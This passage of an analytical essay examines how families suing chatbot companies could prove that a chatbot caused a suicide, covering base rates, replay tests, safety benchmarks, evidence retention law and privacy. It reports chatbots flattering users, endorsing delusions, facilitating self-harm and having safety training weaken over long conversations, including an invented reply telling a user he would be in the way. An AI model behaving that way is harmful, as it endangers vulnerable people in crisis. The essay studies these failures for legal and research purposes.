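800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 a year

That is nearly 200 a day. If users open the app on half of all days, about 36,000 of those who died would have used it on their last day by coincidence. Thirty-three lawsuits, some by living plaintiffs, therefore cannot show that ChatGPT raises the suicide rate. They also can't rule out an increase, because most bereaved families never sue and many never see the conversations.

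The total could also conceal large effects, as these invented scenarios show.

| Effect of the chatbot | Suicides among users in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 72,000 |
| Raises everyone's risk by 5 per cent | 75,600 |
| Lowers everyone's risk by 5 per cent | 68,400 |
| Doubles the risk for 1 per cent of users | 72,720 |
| Prevents 4,000 deaths and causes 4,000 others | 72,000 |

Nobody knows the baseline suicide rate among users well enough to tell the effects in the table apart. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, put suicides worldwide at 720,000 to 800,000 a year. The higher figure is about 10 per 100,000, which would raise the expected deaths among users to 80,000, an increase larger than any effect in the table. ChatGPT's users also differ from the world's population in age, income and country.

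A useful comparison group would resemble the users in age, sex, country, psychiatric history and earlier suicide attempts, and be studied over the same months. For a claim about a defect, a better comparison group is people who used a version of the chatbot without the defect.

### A study that could settle it

Rarity is the easiest obstacle to put a number on. Suppose researchers compare two groups of equal size and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The number of suicides they need, counting both groups, is approximately:

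deaths needed = 31 / (ln RR)²

Here ln RR is the natural logarithm of the relative risk. To detect a doubled risk, researchers need about 65 deaths across both groups. If 9 in 100,000 people in the unexposed group die each year, that means following roughly 240,000 people in each group for a year. Detecting a 20 per cent increase takes nearly 5 million in each. No university can recruit that many volunteers, but a chatbot company already has that many customers.

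Researchers would need to link the company's usage records to government death records. In the United States, they can apply to match their subjects against the National Death Index, a federal file that is open to health research but not to litigants. The company could send names and birth dates to an independent body, which would match the records and then remove these identifiers. Researchers would receive a table with dates of use, hours, model version, safety flags and any date of suicide, but no names or messages. They would work on a secure computer, follow a plan they had made public before seeing the data, and publish only totals. Many people sign up without their real name, so some deaths would go unmatched.

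Reverse causation is harder to rule out. Researchers could compare each dead user's last week with that person's earlier weeks, so that a lifelong illness could not explain any increase in use. But a crisis may itself lead a person to talk to the chatbot more, so an increase in the last week would prove little.

Randomisation would solve that problem, and companies are well placed to do it. OpenAI reported in May that it had compared replies with and without a new safety feature in internal tests. It could introduce the next such feature to a randomly chosen half of its 800 million users, and to the other half a month later. Researchers would expect about 3,000 suicides in each half during that month, enough to detect a difference of 7 or 8 per cent. If they could match only one death in ten to a user, they could still detect an increase of about a quarter. They should plan a separate analysis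 of users whom the software had flagged before the feature arrived, because an effect limited to a few vulnerable people would disappear in the average. The delay would be ethical only if nobody yet knew whether the feature worked and the company had no good reason to think it saved lives.

Such a trial would test only one feature, so a family blaming a different defect would need another trial. Comparing users with non-users would still require matching them, which might miss hidden differences between the groups. But a matched study of several million people would be far better evidence of general causation than anything either side can now give a jury. A company has reason to hesitate to run such studies, because a finding of harm would help every family that sues it.

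## What experiments on the model show

Engineers can test directly whether a safer chatbot would have written something different to a particular man, because they can run the same conversation again. A jury could not learn this from a study of users, even one that covered millions of them.

### The replay test

In a replay test, engineers rerun a conversation many times on the original system and on an altered one, then compare how often each gives an unsafe reply. Daniel, the invented user, cancelled a visit to his brother two minutes after a chatbot told him he would only be in the way. To test that reply, an engineer would restore the model version that wrote it, the system instructions, any stored memories, the safety filters and every earlier message. She would generate the reply 200 times, change one feature, such as the memory, and generate it another 200 times. Clinicians would then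 mark the unsafe replies without knowing which system had written them.

Suppose they mark 60 of the original system's replies as unsafe (30 per cent) and 6 of the alternative's (3 per cent). If the change only ever removes unsafe replies, the alternative would have avoided 54 of the 60:

share of unsafe replies avoided = (30 − 3) / 30 = 90 per cent

This is the probability-of-causation formula again, with a relative risk of 10. If the alternative sometimes fails where the original would have been safe, fewer of its failures coincide with the original's, so it avoids more than 90 per cent of the original's failures.

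So there is a 90 per cent chance that the safer design would not have given Daniel that reply, which is the first of the two links his family has to prove. For both links together to be more likely than not, the chance that he would have lived without the reply must exceed 0.5 / 0.9, or about 56 per cent. On the same assumption, a design that only halved the rate of unsafe replies would not be enough, even if jurors were certain that he would have lived without the reply.

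With 200 runs each, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 90 per cent figure is about 77 to 96 per cent, so the required chance could be anywhere from 52 to 65 per cent. With 2,000 runs each and the same rates, the interval narrows to 87 to 92 per cent. Extra runs cost little, so a lawyer should ask why an expert stopped at 200.

The company can point out that a low failure rate per reply becomes a higher one over a whole conversation. If Daniel's last conversation had ten equally risky moments and the failures were independent, the alternative would still give at least one unsafe reply in 26 per cent of such conversations (1 − 0.97¹⁰), compared with 97 per cent for the original. The company could argue that one unsafe reply would have been enough to lead to the harm.

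The family can answer that a safer design might also have saved Daniel by ending the session. Suppose jurors put the chance that the reply was decisive at only 45 per cent. The chance that the safer design would have saved him by avoiding that reply is then 0.9 × 0.45, or 40.5 per cent. If the design would also have ended the session, and that would have saved him in a fifth of the remaining cases, the total rises to 52.4 per cent. But *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that a chatbot's withdrawal from the conversation may leave people feeling abandoned or discourage them from seeking help, and jurors would have to allow for that risk too.

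### Restoring the original system

A single rerun proves little because the software draws its words at random. If the original system gives a particular kind of reply once in 1,000 runs, 200 runs will probably miss it, and the company may wrongly conclude that the system could not have written it. *DelusionEval* took one reply per prompt from each model, which is enough to estimate averages over thousands of prompts but not to judge how likely one decisive message was. *Beyond Simulations* is a better guide because it collected 100 answers from each of four models to each of 30 questions about suicide.

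Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. If the graders wrongly mark 3 per cent of safe replies as unsafe, the alternative's six failures could all be mistakes. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so the two sides should settle what counts as unsafe before anyone sees the results.

A rerun without the original settings can make the system look safer than it was. *DelusionEval* reran GPT-4o on excerpts from harmed users' logs and found sycophancy at a rate of 35.5 per cent, against 62.2 per cent in the original logs, and facilitation of harm at 6.7 per cent, against 11.7 per cent. A defence lawyer who used this gap to argue that the logs were unrepresentative would be partly right, because the excerpts were chosen for containing harmful replies, so fresh replies would look better even from an identical system. But the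 rerun also lacked the original system instructions, memories and exact model version, and more than a third of the original replies came from other or unidentified models. An expert can separate these explanations by first replaying ordinary messages from the same log. If the replies don't match the original ones even there, the restored system is missing something.

The original model may also be unavailable. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29, 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, it removed the version called chatgpt-4o-latest four days later from the API, the interface through which outside programmers use a model. The May 2024 version was due to be shut down on October 23. Two dated versions from August and November 2024 remain, and OpenAI plans to shut them down on January 14, 2027. Neither is certain to match the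 version Adam Raine or Zane Shamblin used in 2025.

After OpenAI shuts down a model, the standard API no longer accepts requests for it, but OpenAI may still have it and offers some customers dedicated access. To test it, a family's expert will therefore probably need OpenAI's cooperation or a court order, and OpenAI will need to have kept the right version.

Changing only one feature is difficult. An engineer can switch off memory or rewrite the system instructions, but sycophancy comes from training, and replacing GPT-4o with a newer model changes many other things at once. An expert with access to the model's internals might instead adjust one trait with the technique that Kirk and colleagues used to make Llama's responses more or less relationship-seeking.

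### A user who would have answered differently

A replay is most reliable for a single reply, because everything Daniel typed before it stays the same. If that reply had been different, he might have typed something else next, and the rest of the real log would no longer follow from the conversation.

*DelusionEval* avoids this problem by returning to the real transcript before each new reply, but a safer model must then continue from the old model's harmful messages, which it might never have written. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) instead regenerated every reply and kept the user's messages fixed, after checking that those messages would still be plausible. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, also fixed the user's messages. They acknowledge that when a model asked how the user was feeling,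 it got an answer about the everyday task instead.

A second language model can also play the user. It can react to each new reply and produce hundreds of versions of the same conversation, with a user who is evasive in one and angry in another. This is a good way to test whether a chatbot stays safe whatever the user does, but it doesn't reliably show what a particular user would have done.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people and found the simulated users excessively cooperative, with little realistic frustration or ambiguity. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that success rates on shopping tasks shifted by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. A simulated Daniel might therefore accept a hotline number more readily than the real Daniel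 would have, which would make the safer design look more effective than it is and favour his family.

Nobody has shown that simulated suicidal users behave like real ones. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients with real users, but only in conversations without any sign of risk, because the original studies had excluded people at risk. A simulator trained on Daniel's own messages would write like him, but those messages contain no evidence of how he would have responded to advice he never received.

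### How chatbots answer suicidal users

In a 2025 study from RAND, an American research organisation, Ryan McBain and colleagues asked chatbots 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had graded by risk. According to Peart and colleagues, the chatbots avoided direct answers to the riskiest questions but did not generally become more cautious as risk increased. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* adds that responses to intermediate-risk questions were inconsistent and that ChatGPT kept giving an outdated hotline number. Tests with single questions are relevant to a claim that a chatbot supplied dangerous information, but much less relevant to a claim that a user depended on one for months.

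*DistressBench* covers a wider range of failures. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and listed what a good reply to each should contain. The best of 25 models met 88.4 per cent of the weighted criteria and the median model met 71.4 per cent. The clinicians' reference replies met 98.7 per cent, though the clinicians could see the criteria as they wrote. Most models avoided harmful content but did not do enough to help. In 35.3 per cent of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one safety step or source of help that the clinicians wanted. This finding supports a complaint that a chatbot did too little, which is legally weaker than a complaint that it encouraged a suicide.

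Peart and colleagues tested whether chatbots notice distress that a user mentions only in passing. With three mental health support workers, they wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, then added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The signs appeared either together in the last message or one at a time. They compared the chatbots' final replies in more than 7,400 conversations, including some without signs, with what the support workers would expect.

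| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers barely lowered their expectations when the signs were spread out, so the models' weaker replies are hard to defend as good judgement. But the researchers used the API without system instructions, and the finished products may have extra safeguards. None of the signs amounted to an open crisis, whereas Adam and Zane both wrote plainly about suicide. These results would therefore be more useful to a family whose son had only hinted at it.

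GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard in only 3 per cent of conversations with scattered signs, but it had the highest overall score in *K-Bench*, 98.96 out of 100. *K-Bench* simulates patients in mental health conversations, while the user in Peart's test asks for help with dinner. Each side's expert could choose a reputable test that favours the client's case, so a judge should ask which test is closer to the real user's conversations.

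### The models in the lawsuits and their successors

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that in difficult conversations about self-harm, clinicians had found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, the model that many of the lawsuits blame. That is a large improvement for users, but it would do little to help a family prove causation in court. If the update only removed bad answers, it would have had a 52 per cent chance of preventing any given bad reply. To show that the update would more likely than not have prevented the harm, the family would have to show that the reply was at least 96 per cent likely to have been decisive.

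The differences in *DelusionEval* are larger. The rate of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief, was about 50 per cent for GPT-4o and 15.6 per cent for GPT-5.4. The rate of facilitating harm fell from 6.7 per cent to below 1 per cent. These rates are averages over excerpts from 18 people's logs and could be very different for one user's conversation.

Google's models have improved less clearly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of delusional behaviour in the same test was 64.1 per cent. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) placed the newer Gemini 3 Pro in the same high-risk group as GPT-4o. These findings could help Joel Gavalas prove a defect if the version his son used behaved similarly. None of these comparisons includes a Character.AI model.

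### Whether safeguards weaken over long conversations

OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. Anthropic has publicly described similar difficulties, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026).

Researchers have since measured the effect of earlier conversation. In *DelusionEval*, when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 per cent of cases, and in 41.1 per cent when it also received 350 earlier messages. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted statements with and without suicidal thoughts at different points in therapy transcripts, then had models and eight clinicians classify them. Every family of models became less accurate the later a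 statement appeared, while the clinicians did as well after 200 turns as at the start. Eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians at 200 turns. The study tested only classification, and a model may recognise danger and still reply badly.

The effect of a long conversation also depends on the model. Nicholls and colleagues gave five models the same 116-turn history, in which a researcher played a man who came to believe he lived in a computer simulation. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to become less safe as they received more of the history, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly.

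In tests on finished products, the way a user's disclosures are presented can also change the response. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the consumer apps of ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*. The apps intervened in time in 21 of 24 cases when one prompt listed everything the user had disclosed and told the model to consider it all, but in only 12 of 24 ordinary conversations. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such gap.

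A family that blames weakened safeguards should therefore run tests on its own chat log. An engineer could replay the same final message after none, 50, 200 and all of the earlier messages. If the rate of unsafe replies rose from 2 to 30 per cent as more of the conversation was included, the family would have good evidence that the earlier messages had changed the reply, and that starting a new conversation would have made the reply safer.

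### Was a safer design available at the time?

Some remedies look simple. When Kalinich and colleagues repeated the instructions late in a therapy transcript, the leading models typically recovered 89 per cent of the accuracy they had lost. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that delusional language escalated much less when the model adjusted its replies to a running score of the user's delusions. OpenAI has added "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT take account of earlier warning signs within and across conversations.

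But Adam died in April 2025 and Zane in July, before any of these results appeared. Nicholls and colleagues argue that the safer models prove the harm is preventable. That argument is persuasive for chatbots released now, but the two safer models came out in November and December 2025, so they are weaker evidence of what OpenAI could have built in spring 2025.

An older model might be better evidence for the families. GPT-4 Turbo, which came out before GPT-4o, had a rate of delusional behaviour of only 32.3 per cent in *DelusionEval*. But it discouraged harm in only 13.2 per cent of replies, compared with 25.0 per cent in the original logs. Keeping the older model might therefore have reduced one defect and made another worse.

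OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares versions of GPT-5 from August 15 and October 3, 2025. In those seven weeks, the score on a difficult mental health test rose from 27 to 93 per cent, and the score on a test about self-harm intent rose from 87 to 93 per cent. A family could argue that since OpenAI improved GPT-5 this quickly, it could have made similar improvements to GPT-4o before releasing it. OpenAI could reply that it relied on research and expert advice it did not have earlier.

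Jurors may not hear all of this evidence, because Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars plaintiffs from using a company's later safety improvements to prove that the earlier design was defective. Plaintiffs may still use them to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that. California's version of the rule is narrower. The state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does not apply to strict liability claims.

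### What no replay can measure

If engineers restored the version of ChatGPT that assured Zane Shamblin he was not stalling, and found that a design available in July 2025 would nearly always have responded to his question as a sign of doubt, his parents would have strong evidence of a defect, a feasible alternative and the first causal link. The engineers still could not tell the jury whether a different answer would have led Zane to call his father. Any estimate of the chance that the reply was decisive has to be based on evidence about Zane himself, such as his long delay and his regret about missing his brother's graduation, and more runs of the model would not raise it.

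## What developers should record and keep

An engineer cannot replay a conversation without the original model, and an expert can misread a log that has gaps. But American law leaves chatbot companies largely free to discard models and logs until they expect a lawsuit. The table lists what a company would have to keep for a court to examine causation properly.

| Record | Causal question it helps to answer |
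|---|---|
| Every message with its time, edits and deletions | What did the user read, and what did he do next? |
| Model version and system instructions | Which system wrote the reply? |
| Contents of memory at each reply | Did stored memories change the reply? |
| Sampling settings | How likely was the system to write it? |
| Safety scores and actions taken | What could the company have noticed, and what did it do? |
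| Warnings shown and the user's response | Did he see the warning, and did he follow it? |
| Age signals | Would a version for teenagers have treated him differently? |
| Human review | Did anyone at the company read the messages in time to act? |
| Design decisions and pre-release tests | Was a safer design available then? |
| A runnable copy of each retired model | Would the safer design have replied differently? |

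The message record should include replies that the user rejected or rewrote. Character Technologies said that Sewell Setzer had edited some of his character's messages, and a record of who wrote each version would have quickly settled whether he had. If a user deletes a message, the company should at least record when they did so.

Sampling settings look like a technicality, but they can change the result of a replay test. The model gives each possible next word a score, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the highest one:

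probability of a word ∝ exp(score / temperature)

Suppose the software must choose between a safe word and a harmful one, and the safe word scores 2 points higher. At a temperature of 1, it picks the harmful word about 12 per cent of the time. At 0.5, it does so about 2 per cent of the time. An expert who used the wrong setting could therefore understate that chance more than sixfold.

For warnings, the company should record whether a hotline number appeared on the screen and whether the user tapped it. For human review, it should record who read the messages, when, and what that person was allowed to do. In September 2025 OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Under such a policy, showing that an employee read a message does not prove that the user would have received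 help.

Developers should date their design records and include the safer options they rejected, with their reasons. With ordinary software, an expert could also read the code to find out why the program did something. But National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as writing that "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level", why generative AI makes its choices. That is the best argument for keeping a runnable copy of the model. Storage is cheap, because a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on one drive. Maintaining the filters, software and hardware the model needs is harder.

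### When the duty to keep evidence begins

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. In California, the duty begins when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, which means likely and not merely possible. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a school's cameras had filmed the minutes around an alleged assault on a pupil. An assistant principal watched the video but assumed that a security officer had saved it, and the system erased it after 14 days. The school district relied on a state rule that protects routine deletion in good faith. The California Court of Appeal held that the rule gives no protection once the duty to preserve has begun.

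Unlike the school, which knew which pupil was involved, a chatbot company may not know that a user has died until a lawyer writes to it. Adam Raine's parents sued four months after his death. Willison notes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that OpenAI's policy at the time was to keep temporary chats for 30 days. If Adam had used a temporary chat on the day he died, it would have expired in mid-May, before his parents sued.

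A safety flag probably doesn't trigger the duty either. More than a million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in their ChatGPT conversations, and the coordinated litigation includes 33 suits, so any one flag is very unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

### What a judge can do about lost evidence

*Gavalas* and *Lyons* are in federal court, where Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to lost electronic evidence. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015), the judge must first find that the company should have preserved the data in anticipation of litigation, that it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that further discovery cannot restore or replace the data. If the loss has harmed the other side's case, the judge can then order only the measures needed to cure that harm.

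The harshest sanctions require a finding that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The judge can then decide the case against the company, or instruct jurors that they may or must draw an adverse inference, meaning they assume the missing data was unfavourable to the company. The *Judicature* article *Rule 37(e)* (2015) explains that a judge who finds only carelessness can still impose milder measures, such as treating particular facts as proved or letting lawyers tell the jury about the missing records.

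Federal judges cannot use state law to get around these limits, according to a later article, *Amended Rule 37(e)*. California state judges have more freedom. In *Victor Valley*, the trial judge found that the district had been careless rather than dishonest, but still imposed sanctions that left it almost no defence. The appeals court agreed that he could impose sanctions but told him to consider whether milder ones would be enough.

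A family generally cannot bring a separate suit over the destruction of evidence. California's Supreme Court first ruled out such claims against an opponent in the same litigation. In *Temple Community Hospital v. Superior Court* (George, 1999), it also ruled out claims against outsiders for intentionally destroying evidence.

### The laws on companion chatbots

California and New York now regulate companion chatbots, but neither state's law requires companies to keep conversations. Since January 2026, California's *SB 243* has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and referring users to crisis services. The law also requires a disclaimer that these chatbots may not suit some minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. A record of who saw the disclaimer could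 therefore matter in a failure-to-warn claim.

A California law requires companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 1, 2027, and lets people injured by a violation sue (Plural Policy, 2025). According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the report must give the number of crisis referrals without identifying any user. That total won't show a jury whether a particular user saw a referral. OpenAI may also have to comply, because the law's definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, although the same analysis contrasts companion apps with "general-use models such as ChatGPT".

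New York's law has been in force since November 2025. Companies must make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services, under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). Companies must also remind users every three hours during long conversations that they are not talking to a human, according to the business group EACCNY. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek civil penalties. Peart and colleagues object that both states' laws cover only open expressions of suicidal thoughts and miss distress that emerges gradually. A company that logged only what these laws cover would have no record of the weeks of ordinary conversation before the crisis.

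The European Union's AI Act requires logs from some AI systems, but probably not from most chatbots. Article 12 says that high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months. EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary companion or general-purpose chatbot is usually in neither group. If a chatbot were covered, the six-month minimum would still be too short for many lawsuits.

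### The New York Times preservation order

For several months in 2025, a copyright case forced OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted. The New York Times and other newspapers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it reproduced their articles. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to save everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI objected that many privacy laws give people a right to deletion, and by May it still had not said whether it would set those chats aside. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then ordered it to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

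In June, Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order to preserve user data. He thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on October 9, ended that duty as of September 26. OpenAI must keep what it had already saved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep saving chats from accounts linked to a list of websites.

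The order may have preserved evidence for the suicide cases by accident. Zane Shamblin died in July 2025, so OpenAI should still have any chats he deleted in the two months before his death. A British family could not count on deleted chats having been kept. No judge in a suicide case is known to have ordered a search of the archive.

Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million anonymised conversations. OpenAI compared this to making Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* reports that he considered users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose phone calls were secretly recorded, because users give their messages to OpenAI voluntarily.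 A sample like this could show how often ChatGPT gives ordinary users the kinds of replies the families complain about, but a protective order restricts how the newspapers' lawyers and experts can use this one.

In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). If a company avoids writing formal memos about safety, a court may therefore read its executives' private notes instead.

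The newspapers asked for sanctions in July. They accuse OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment from O'Brien and Noveck (2026) for *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. No ruling on sanctions has been reported.

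Susskind (2026) concludes from this litigation, in *Discoverability of AI Data*, that courts treat AI conversations like any other electronic evidence, which includes asking whether the effort is proportionate. Wang refused to make the Times hand over its own staff's AI logs, partly because lawyers would have needed more than 1,300 hours to review over 80,000 entries. The average log in the study by Moore and colleagues had some 20,600 messages. Reviewing it at the same speed would take about 335 hours, which seems proportionate in a case about a death.

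### Who may read Stein-Erik Soelberg's chats

The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Soelberg, killed her and then himself, alleges that OpenAI has refused to give it the full history of his conversations with ChatGPT. Much of what is public comes from videos of the chats that he posted online. He chose what to post, so the videos may leave out replies that challenged his delusions, or replies worse than the ones he posted.

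As far as is known, OpenAI has not publicly explained the refusal. It could argue that Adams had no right to her son's private messages while he was alive, and that her estate gained no such right when he died. But in *Raine* OpenAI insists that only a full reading of the log is fair, and that seems just as true of Soelberg's log.

Soelberg's own estate has a better claim to the chats, because its administrator takes over his legal rights. Most states have a law on dead people's online accounts, but legislators wrote it with email in mind. It generally protects the contents of messages unless the user consented or a court orders disclosure. The two estates are suing in different courts, so two judges may have to set terms for lawyers' access to the same log.

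In April 2026, San Francisco judge Harold Kahn gave OpenAI a few days to send a man's ChatGPT logs to his ex-girlfriend's lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. She claimed that he would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her and that she was in immediate danger. Adams's estate cannot claim such danger. But if a court can give her lawyers a living man's chats, Soelberg's privacy is a weak reason to withhold his from a court altogether.

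### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, and the harm it covers includes death and medically recognised damage to psychological health. A family does not have to prove that the company was careless.

The family must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once the family has shown that its claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

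A court must presume causation if the product was defective and the harm is "typically consistent" with that defect. A company would dispute whether suicide is typically consistent with sycophancy, and researchers have not yet answered that question. The court must also presume a defect, causation or both if the family shows they are likely but technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

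American plaintiffs get much less help. They can already demand documents in discovery, but they must prove causation themselves. If a defendant fails to disclose evidence, the court presumes causation only if a judge imposes that presumption as a sanction. Having to show only that causation is "likely" should help plaintiffs most in countries such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be fully convinced. It may not be much easier than the existing standard in Ireland, where a plaintiff already needs to show only that causation is more likely than not.

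The directive also doesn't settle the old dispute over whether words can be a defective product. Under its preamble, information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. The EU's highest court held under the previous directive, in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), that a newspaper was not defective even though its health column gave a reader harmful advice about horseradish. A family will argue that the software that produced a chatbot's replies was defective, and the company will respond that the replies are information too.

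The 27 member states have until December 9 to write the directive into national law, and it is unclear how many will be on time. A directive does not directly bind private companies, so a family's lawyer will need to check EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, for the national laws that governments have reported. In a country that is late, judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. Britain has left the EU and still uses its Consumer Protection Act 1987.

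### How long to keep the record

The periods in this table are proposals, and no law requires them.

| Event | Proposed retention |
|---|---|
| A user deletes a chat with no sign of risk | Seal it at once and erase it after 90 days |
| The software responds to signs of suicide risk | Seal that chat and the account's previous 90 days of chats for 30 months, or until a child is 20 and a half |
| The company learns of a death or serious self-harm, or a family, coroner or police force asks for records | Freeze the account and keep the matching model until any case ends, or for 30 months if nobody sues |
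| The company retires a model, filter or set of system instructions | Keep a runnable copy for ten years |
| The company finishes a safety test or rejects a safer design | Keep the results and reasons for ten years |

Families in California usually have two years to sue over a death, so keeping records for 30 months leaves some margin. For an injured child, the two years normally start at age 18. Keeping records for ten years matches the directive's usual outer limit for claims. Keeping deleted chats for 90 days would give a bereaved family time to ask for them, although European privacy law may require developers to erase them sooner.

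The second proposal is the hardest to justify, because nearly all the people in that archive would have come to no harm. A company could shrink the archive by sealing only the most alarming conversations, but it would lose many that matter. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88 per cent of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact.

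### Privacy and the fear of being overheard

A chat about suicide may be the most private thing a person ever writes, and it often contains other people's secrets as well. A user might describe his sister's abortion, for example, when she hasn't agreed to let OpenAI keep the story for 30 months. In September 2026, two OpenAI users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

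Longer retention could also deter people from seeking help. Peart and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who believed a virtual interviewer was fully automated were less afraid to disclose things about themselves, and showed more sadness, than those who believed they were talking to a person. If people confide in a chatbot because they think nobody is listening, a notice about sealed copies and courts might stop some of them from doing so, and any resulting deaths would never appear in a lawsuit.

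A company could reduce the risk by encrypting the stored chats and having an independent custodian hold the key. A thief would then have to break into both, and an employee could not browse the chats. But someone must be able to open the archive, and police or a divorcing spouse's lawyer might also ask a court for access. A statute could limit the archive's use to claims that the user was harmed or harmed someone else. Until legislators pass one, a company can't honestly promise users that nobody else will read their chats.

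Handing the archive itself to a third party would stop the company from quietly deleting it, but would also create a single target for hackers. Because of *Temple*, a family in California could not rely on suing a custodian that deliberately destroyed the records, so the custodian's contract would need to include penalties for doing so.

Families may also doubt that a company has left the log unaltered. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text, and changing even one letter produces a different code. The company can link the codes:

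code for message n = hash(message n + code for message n − 1)

If a developer deposits the latest hash of its conversation log with an outside party every night, it cannot later change an old message without producing hashes that no longer match. It can still erase a message's text and keep only the hash, provided it added random characters before hashing so that nobody can guess a short message by trial and error. But hashes can't prove that the record was complete or accurate when the developer made it.

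Next of kin should have access to the conversation log, but only through a judge, who could appoint a neutral lawyer to read it first and remove passages about other people that have no bearing on the death. This would not help a user who never wanted his parents to know what he had written, and some users have good reason to fear the relatives who would ask for the log. It is also hard to decide which passages bear on the death, since a secret about the user's sister, for example, may be what upset him.

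### The incentive not to measure

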